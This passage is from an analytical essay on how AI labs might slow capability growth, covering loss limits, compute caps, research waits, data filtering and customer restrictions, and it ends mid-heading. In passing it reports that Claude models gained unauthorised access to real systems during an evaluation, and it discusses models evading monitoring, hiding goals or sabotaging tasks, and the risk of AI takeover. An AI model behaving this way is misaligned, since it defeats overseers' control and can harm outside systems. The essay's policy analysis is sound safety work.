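A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. One that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the second predictor has a perplexity of 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

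On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers base "common limits" on them. Developers would commit not to train past a limit defined by loss and other measurements until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He expects models to gain transformative new abilities when log-perplexity falls to around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what those abilities will be.

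Pachocki wants an industry standard, which would be coordinated pacing. But a lab could act alone by adopting a limit before its rivals do.

A loss limit could become relevant suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR, which cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI would need 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the older rate, but less than seven weeks at the newer one, which leaves little time to invent a new way of monitoring models. The newer rate comes from less than a year of data, so it could easily change.

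Comparing labs is difficult because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of errors in the formula above is 900 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its loss is 0.69, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's window. The labs also test on different private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion caused by token counts. A lab that sets limits on its own doesn't have this problem, since it only needs to compare its models with its own earlier ones.

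Kaplan's objections apply to a single lab as well. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduced some of his figures, which set loss beside a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks:

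| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Under a loss limit, all three Sonnets would have been equally acceptable.

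Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can shift its loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a lab could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model's perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would notice that, but might have more trouble with a lab that had changed its training objective for reasons that could be legitimate.

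The third objection is that a limit would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another point from Kaplan's post, that labs could use the wait to find better ways to train, which is the overhang problem again.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure leaves out advances beyond pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models might be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal because labs could add other limits to it later. They would like it much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, so that fewer unused improvements built up.

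Instead of a single limit, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These measures cover reinforcement learning and are closer to the dangers that people are worried about. But Anthropic and METR struggled in August to determine how much AI is accelerating AI research. Testing for evasion is also a problem because Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

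For a lab acting alone, combining a loss limit with a limit on a capability score looks better than using either one. The loss limit would catch better pretraining methods that an operations count misses, and the score limit would catch gains from reinforcement learning. Neither would stop the lab from storing up improvements to use later.

### How fast Anthropic is improving

The amount of progress lost to a delay also depends on how fast the lab was moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure that speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

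METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on AECI scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

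When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only a factor of 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make its later growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. The baseline was also already fast, since Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, just after METR's comparison period began.

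METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stressed how uncertain this was. Readers can't check the reasoning in much detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

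At METR's central rate, Anthropic makes about 1.9 years of progress in a year, measured at its earlier pace. If it had stopped all capability research for six weeks and recovered none of the lost time, it would still have made about 1.7 years of progress. The actual delay is milder. It may well give Anthropic useful time before a particular model exists, but a single delay of this length does little to offset the acceleration.

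### The 14-day wait

Amodei's other measure targets the acceleration more directly. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. Lotz reported that Amodei called the wait experimental and presented it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommends that legislation require a wait of more than 60 days. He may favour a longer wait in law because it would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

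During the wait, researchers can continue to use the previous model. They lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them, so 14 days of waiting costs much less than 14 days of progress. If the wait lasts d days, and research proceeds at speed s_old with the previous model and s_new with the new one, the time added to the development cycle is

added time = d × (1 − s_old / s_new)

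Suppose a lab produces a new frontier model every 120 days, and its research speed is 2 with the newest model, in line with METR's estimate, and 1.8 with the previous one. The 1.8 is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement. The 14-day wait then adds 14 × (1 − 1.8/2), or 1.4 days, to each 120-day cycle.

For comparison, if the lab had no AI help during the wait, and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up from 1 to 2, research would run at 1.2 and the 14-day wait would add 5.6 days. The table gives the same calculation for longer waits, including 90 days, which is a more demanding version of what Amodei recommends.

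| Length of wait | Added if the lab uses the previous model | Added if the lab uses no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 days | 5.6 days |
| 60 days | 6 days | 24 days |
| 90 days | 9 days | 36 days |

METR measured how fast models improved, which isn't quite the same as how fast researchers worked, so the figures are rough. They also leave out compounding. If a slower cycle produces a slightly weaker model, that model will give slightly less help with the next one. On the other hand, a lab that would have spent two weeks testing a new model before using it for research loses nothing by promising to wait 14 days.

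On these assumptions, Anthropic's wait slows capability growth by about 1%. The benefit would be much larger if a new model were far more useful for research than the one before. For instance, with s_old at 1.2 and s_new at 3, a 14-day wait would add more than eight days of delay. Researchers would also most want time to look for problems after such a sudden jump. If a model has learned to hide its goals or sabotage its tasks, two weeks of testing might reveal this before it has helped to design its successor.

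The wording leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as capability research. The wait begins only after training, so a strict version would need to specify whether researchers may use the unfinished model during training.

A wait of a fixed number of days takes up a larger share of the time between new models as that time gets shorter. If labs produced a new frontier model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would keep each model out of capability research until its successor was ready. A 14-day wait would leave each model available for that research for about three quarters of the 60 days.

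## Spending less compute and staff time on capability research

Once a delay ends, the lab goes back to full speed. A lab that wants to slow down for longer can give capability research less compute and fewer people.

The bluntest version is a cap on the total number of chips the lab runs. The lab would have to choose between research and customers, and it could protect its research by turning customers away. A cap would also be expensive, because labs commit to chips long before they use them and would probably still have to pay for any they left idle. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put Anthropic's chip contracts at about $800 billion.

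A cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research avoids most of this. The lab keeps its chips and customers, and can sell the computing time that its researchers give up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and saying that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Anthropic also warned that if its needs changed, it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to them. Time on some chips set up for training might therefore be hard to sell to customers.

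There is plenty of research compute to cut. According to Downing, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

A cap on research's share of compute weakens as the lab grows. If a lab cuts research from 60% of its compute to 15% and then quadruples its chips, its researchers have as much compute as they started with.

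### The 15% cap

The most detailed plan of this kind came out in November 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute, with an outside auditor checking the figures, and then move compute away from capability research. They illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
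|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers get 32 of the 46 percentage points cut from capability research, so this is mainly a plan to sell more of the lab's existing models. The share for non-capability research nearly triples, but that adds only seven points.

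In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems improve themselves at a runaway pace, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any detail. If only one lab adopted the cap, it could delay only its own progress.

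The plan depends on telling capability research apart from everything else. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job on their chips, then use AI and human reviewers to classify each one. They count a job as capability research if it helps capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and the lab's own use of its models for any of these. If the lab trains on its conversations with customers, the compute behind those conversations also counts, and makes up two of the 66 points in the example.

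Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition of capability research is hard to give, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from permitted work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly would rather count some harmless work as capability research than exclude useful capability work. They note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it, partly because they think a lab should be able to spend its remaining compute on safety.

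In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research's share of compute to be about as good as, or slightly better than, a wait before using new models for research, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. They say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has longer-term benefits.

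### How much a smaller share slows research

Cutting research compute by three quarters probably does not cut progress by three quarters. Researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, and some of their work needs little compute. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, represents this with a simple formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026):

pace of progress = φ × (x × K)^½

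Here K is the lab's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ is how much the lab's current best model helps with research, so it rises as models improve. The exponent of one half means a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast.

Suppose a lab cuts the share of its compute used for capability research from 50% to 12.5%. If the pace of research scales with the square root of research compute, cutting that compute to a quarter halves the pace. If the lab's total compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in 12 months. A 12.5% share then provides as much research compute as 50% did at the start, and the lab is back to its original pace.

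The lab is still behind where it would have been. Without the cut, it would have had four times its original research compute after those 12 months, along with a stronger model to help its researchers. To hold research compute constant instead, it would have to halve the share again every six months.

Gan applies the formula to the stretch from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure borrowed from the AI Futures Project. Gan works out the effect of halving the research share, and the same formula gives the result for a cut to 12.5%:

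| Research share | Pace at the start | Time needed if compute doubles every six months | Time needed if compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 71% | 22.1 months | 25.5 months |
| 12.5% | 50% | 26.6 months | 36 months |

The delay is much shorter if compute is growing, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Cutting the share spent on capability research from 66% to 15%, in line with Dean and Larsen's example and cap, would add about nine months to the same 18 months. They estimate a year, which is somewhat longer but in the same range.

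These parameters are assumptions, and nobody has measured the exponent for a frontier lab. The cut to 12.5% would reduce the pace to 38% of its original level with an exponent of 0.7, but only to 66% with an exponent of 0.3. The time needed to regain the lost research compute, 12 months in this case, depends only on how fast the lab adds chips. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but Gan calls this a fast case. If compute doubled once a year, the recovery would take two years.

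### Taking compute from customers or from research

A lab that wants to do more safety research needs more compute for it. Gan's paper on allocation examines whether to take that compute from customers or from capability research, and compares the two options by the services customers would lose.

When a lab moves compute from customers to safety work, customers get less service now, but new models still arrive on schedule. If the lab takes the compute from capability research instead, current service stays the same and better models arrive later. The delay lowers the danger by giving safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means the lab runs each existing model for longer, and those models are dangerous too. In Gan's baseline, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

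Whether this advantage justifies the delay depends on how much of the lab's compute customers can use once capability research is finished and its chips become free. If they can use more than 63.5%, they benefit a lot from an early finish and lose less by giving up some service now than by waiting longer for those chips. If they can use less than that, capability research should give up some compute too.

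The answer also depends on how much the lab already spends on research, because a lab with a large research share loses less time for each point it gives up. In Gan's model, once research uses 64% of compute, taking compute from research delays the lab less than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use every freed chip. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from research. The 73% figure doesn't fully support this conclusion, because some of that spending presumably went to uses other than capability research, such as safety work. Gan's inputs also allow for paying customers using as much as 38%, which would leave 62% for everything else, below the 64% threshold.

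The model includes only one lab and represents a rival only as a 12-month limit on delay. It also assumes that capability research eventually ends, whereas a real lab might continue indefinitely and never free its research chips to serve customers. There would then be no reward for finishing early, which strengthens the argument for taking compute from research.

Gan finds that safety research should get more compute early, wherever the compute comes from, because knowledge gained early protects against every later model. In the scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, and the lab spends the compute on safety, most heavily at the start. The probability of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting assumption. More than half of the assumed risk remains in both cases. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures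 Project and describes these results as consequences of risk judgments rather than estimates.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed how it had divided its research compute during one week in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that safety work received about 6% and AI-driven research used about 12%. If research took roughly 70% of the company's total compute, safety work received about 4% of the total, the same share as in Dean and Larsen's imaginary company.

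The six percent figure reflects how little compute safety research uses more than how hard Anthropic is trying. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) included the company's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. A researcher who spends a month looking for deception in a small model may use very few chips. This helps explain why six percent looks low beside Amodei's statement, in his September essay, that Anthropic had "always devoted a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks.

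Gan's formula also suggests that a lab could expand safety research considerably without slowing down much. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6% to 12% and took the increase from capability research, capability research's share would fall from 94% to 88%, and the pace would drop by about 3%. To slow down a lot, a lab would have to move much more compute out of capability research, and most of it would probably have to go to serving customers.

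Anthropic did not commit to spending less compute and staff time on capability research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. Anthropic also presented compute as a possible way to slow down, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to verify compute allocation figures as a first step towards pacing.

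Anthropic has gone further with its staff. Rojas reported that before Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees in November, it had moved dozens from the same model-building teams to alignment and security "for the indefinite future". These people know how Anthropic builds its strongest models, so they should be unusually useful in making those models safe, and their old teams will be weaker without them.

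How much moving researchers slows capability research depends on the size of the teams they left and on what happens to their compute. If it stays with their former colleagues, each remaining researcher has more chips. AI agents can also take over some of the work. IT之家 reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did the grading, so the precise figure deserves some caution. But if agents are taking on this much research, moving people without moving compute may slow a lab's capability research less each year.

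In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had already secured to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up the Superalignment team to do this work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

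Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew, because the 20% referred to compute OpenAI had already secured. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, 20% of the original amount is only 5% of the total after a year and 1.25% after two. A safety pledge should therefore be a share of current compute. A limit on capability research should instead be a fixed amount, because a fixed share would let research compute grow with the company.

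### When safety research makes models stronger

Moving compute and people to safety slows a lab's capability progress less if the safety research also improves its models. For example, training on human ratings, which turned GPT-3 into a useful assistant, came partly out of alignment research. A lab might also build a test to catch a model cheating on programming tasks, then use the same test to train a model to program better.

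Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much it matters that some safety work also advances capabilities. Suppose a lab cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 12.5% and gives the difference to safety. With no overlap, its pace of capability progress would fall to 50% of the original. If a fifth of the added safety work advances capabilities as effectively as ordinary capability research, the lab in effect still spends 20% of its compute on capabilities, and its pace falls only to 63%. If half of the added work does, the pace falls only to 79%. Overlap could easily halve the slowdown, but it would have to be almost complete to cancel it.

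This is much less of a problem for compute that goes to customers, provided the lab doesn't train on their conversations. The overlap matters more for Anthropic's staff transfer, since people who have spent years making models stronger may notice ways to do so while working on alignment. Gan also finds that overlap gives a lab more to lose by committing in advance to a fixed division of compute, because the lab can't know how much its safety work will speed up its capability work.

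Dean and Larsen's strict definition deals with the overlap by counting mixed work as capability research. This protects the slowdown, but it also makes some of the most useful safety research compete with ordinary capability projects for the same 15%. A manager with a product to ship might well cut the safety project first. A lab could reserve part of the 15% for mixed safety work, which would slow its other capability research further. It could also exempt such work from the cap, but that would give it an incentive to describe ordinary capability research as safety research.

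## Leaving dangerous capabilities out of a model

Cutting capability research holds back a model's useful skills along with its dangerous ones. A lab could instead keep improving its models and leave out only the dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of how to make a biological weapon or skill at breaking into computers.

A lab can avoid teaching a model a dangerous capability by taking the relevant material out of the pretraining data or leaving the relevant tasks out of reinforcement learning. It can also train a finished model further until it loses the capability, which researchers call unlearning. Either method, if it works, produces a less capable model. People often confuse these methods with blocking, where the model keeps the capability and the lab trains it to refuse dangerous requests or runs classifiers that stop them.

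### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's most capable products rely on blocking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the latest versions are one underlying model with different safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, like the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pair released in June.

Anthropic left none of Mythos's capabilities out of Fable, so a customer who gets past Fable's safeguards can use all of them, and so can a thief who copies the weights. Safeguards also can't prevent accidents when staff turn them off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during an evaluation without cyber safeguards. A model without hacking skills could not have done that, however badly someone had set up the test.

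The advantage of blocking is that a lab can easily change what it blocks, whereas it can't selectively allow a skill its model never learned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model released on 24 July, describes cyber safeguards in which a probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to stop the exchange. Fable 5's classifiers blocked people from searching for software flaws. With Opus 5, Anthropic allowed everyone to search source code for flaws but still blocked searches of compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to want to search compiled programs because they often lack the source code.

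### Filtering biology out of the training data

The best evidence that a lab can leave knowledge out of a model comes from biology. The main experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), first used a list of technical terms to flag training documents that might concern dangerous biology, then used a classifier to select which of those to drop. This saves computation because most documents never reach the classifier. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full collection.

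Models trained on filtered text did poorly on questions about biology related to weapons, but their general abilities were unaffected. The questions tested "biothreat proxy knowledge", a stand-in for the ability to make a biological weapon.

The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (about 2,500 books' worth of text), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. This is probably because unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights that a little retraining can recover, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

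But filtering has a serious gap, because *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. An AI agent with web access may be able to look up what its developer removed, so filtering works best when the dangerous information is hard to find. The paper also found that filtering complements circuit-breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up.

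Frontier models are much larger than the ones in this experiment. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, who tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering hurt performance on the filtered subject more in larger models. If the trend continues, filtering should work well on frontier models. But frontier models also reason much better, and might use the ordinary biology they still learn to work out some of what was removed. Experiments on small models can't show which effect is stronger.

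Developers already filter the training data for some specialised biology models. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). The data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* still called it an open question whether the results from language models would carry over to models like these.

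Filtering training data removes knowledge, but some dangerous biology depends more on skill. Anthropic's safety policy treats help with known weapons separately from help with inventing new ones. As an early indicator of the ability to invent them, the company gives models some RNA sequences with measured scores, says almost nothing about what the sequences do, and asks for sequences that would score higher. Opus 5 did better on average than at least three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had tried the task. The task mostly requires data analysis and machine learning, so filtering out virology papers would probably have made little difference to the result.

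A longer test supports this. Anthropic asked its models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic cited this as one reason it judged Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Mythos 5. But Opus 5's weakness here is in managing long projects, and any lab will want to fix that for its ordinary customers.

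### Holding down hacking skill

Anthropic has tried to limit hacking skill in models on general sale, starting with Opus 4.7. It released that model in April 2026, about a week after announcing that it would restrict Mythos Preview. In a statement quoted by ITPro, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

The result was at least consistent with success. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi described Opus 4.7 as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cybersecurity. It also scored 20 percentage points below Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tests. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview in general, so a fairer comparison would be with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort to reduce its hacking skill.

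For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training, according to Quartz (2026). This is a milder measure than filtering, because the model can still learn about security from its pretraining data and from ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic tested what the models could do with their safeguards turned off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
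| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage cyber operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented this gap as deliberate. The gap is useful because defenders can fix many flaws without writing an exploit, while attackers need one that works. Leaving out exploitation skills may not explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in other ways. But Opus 5 came close to Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5, on much other work, so the omission probably played a part.

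The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is less encouraging. Anthropic withheld cyber training from both models, yet Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits for Chrome's engine and Opus 5, released eight weeks later, produced 99. General progress brought Opus 5 most of the way to the capabilities of a model that Anthropic offered only to vetted users.

The gap in exploit writing may also matter less in a real attack than it appears to in the table. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking a small, weakly secured company from the inside. Opus 5 completed the institute's standard simulated attack on a company in 8 of 10 attempts. On a harder network with basic defences, it got as far as step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

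These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a patient, well-organised attacker can get far into them without inventing many new exploits. Labs train their models to have those qualities for all kinds of work.

By September the gap had closed on Anthropic's own tests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1, released only three weeks earlier, on every cyber test in the document. Either general progress had made up for the withheld cyber training, or Anthropic had resumed that training. In both cases, its generally available Opus models had trailed the restricted ones for only about five months.

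Anthropic then had to rely more on blocking. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sonnet 5.5 was the first of Anthropic's mid-priced models to need those safeguards. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, was far enough behind Mythos 5 that Anthropic gave it only the protections used for Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### Which skills a lab can separate

A lab can leave something out of a model with little loss of usefulness if the model's other abilities don't depend on it. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens is a fairly good example, because few customers need it and a model can write software or draft contracts without it.

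Hacking is harder to leave out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A programmer who can't recognise unsafe code will write more of it, so a lab that wants its model to write secure software has to teach it something about finding flaws. Writing exploits is more specialised. Opus 5's results suggest that a lab can hold this skill back for a while by not training the model on it, but that general coding ability eventually makes up for much of the missing training.

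AI research skill is probably the hardest to separate. It consists largely of programming, statistics and running experiments, all of which a lab wants its models to do well. Anthropic found Opus 5's AI research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 was level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly ahead. For Fable 5, Anthropic relied on blocking and added safeguards to stop it from helping develop frontier language models. Leaving the skill out would have made Fable a worse coding product and made the same model less useful to Anthropic's own researchers. A lab that wanted to slow AI research for safety's sake might accept a model that was less useful to its researchers, but it could get much of the same effect by limiting how its staff use the model.

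### What one lab's omission achieves

Attackers can choose among models, so leaving a capability out of one lab's model hinders them only while they have no good alternative. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was better at hacking, was available within weeks of Opus 4.7. Weakening Opus 4.7's hacking ability therefore mattered mainly for attackers who could get past Anthropic's safeguards but not OpenAI's, and there may have been few of them. By the end of September, attackers could also download GLM-5.3.

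Omission makes more sense when a lab plans to publish its weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its classifiers, but would need a lot of data and training to restore what a good filter took out of the training data. If the lab's model would have been the strongest one available for download, filtering keeps the dangerous knowledge from attackers until someone publishes an equally strong model without the filter. For a lab that keeps its weights private, filtering serves more as a backup in case the weights are stolen or another safeguard fails.

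Leaving out a capability can also prevent accidents, and this benefit depends less on what rivals do. If a lab's own agents are poor at hacking, they are less likely to break out of a test environment or into another company's servers. Another lab's agents might still do so, but there would be one fewer source of accidents. I don't think a lab should rely on withholding cyber training alone to prevent these accidents, given how quickly Opus 5's cyber skills improved without it.

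Leaving a capability out of a model hurts defenders more than blocking it, because a lab can lift a block for people it trusts. Security researchers can apply to have some of Opus 5's restrictions removed to look for flaws, and companies can apply to use it for penetration testing, in which they attack their own systems to find weak points. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in the company's security product, along with a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. A lab that had left hacking skill out of all its models would have had much less to offer these defenders. It could train a separate specialist model for them, but then someone could steal that model.

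Classifiers also block some harmless work by other customers. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic wrote that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company launched Opus 5.5 with a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked on reducing false alarms.

Filtering biology training data might hurt trusted researchers less than leaving out cybersecurity capabilities would hurt defenders. The researchers could give a filtered model the papers it never saw in training, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the model could use them. An attacker with the same papers could do this too, which is a reason to combine filtering with blocking.

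## Refusing customers and uses

A lab that leaves a skill out of a model withholds it from everyone. To be more selective, the lab can keep the skill but refuse to sell the model to certain customers, or sell it to them on the condition that they don't use it for certain purposes.

A lab can refuse customers based on who they are. Its terms of service list the countries or kinds of owner it won't serve, and it enforces the list by checking new customers and closing accounts. A determined buyer can get around this with a foreign subsidiary, a reseller or a false name. But once the lab has identified a customer covered by the list, it can cut them off without knowing what they do with the model.

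Whether a ban on a use works depends on what the buyer does, so the lab has to monitor the customer or trust them. Anthropic can use its safeguards to help enforce its usage policy on the commercial version of Claude.

Anthropic can't read the military's prompts to Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, or shut down a model it has delivered, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. Claude Gov's monitoring can't intervene, and it records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic's limits on military use are therefore contractual promises that it has no technical way to enforce.

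The commercial version can hinder government customers, though. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. When this became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ended the following March. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

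The contract was worth at least $9 million, though leaked emails showed that Google's managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles.

Palantir, a data analysis company, took over Maven work within a year of Google's contract ending. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Google later returned to military work. It won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022 and dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, almost seven years after making them. That December, it supplied the first model for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform.

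### Facial recognition

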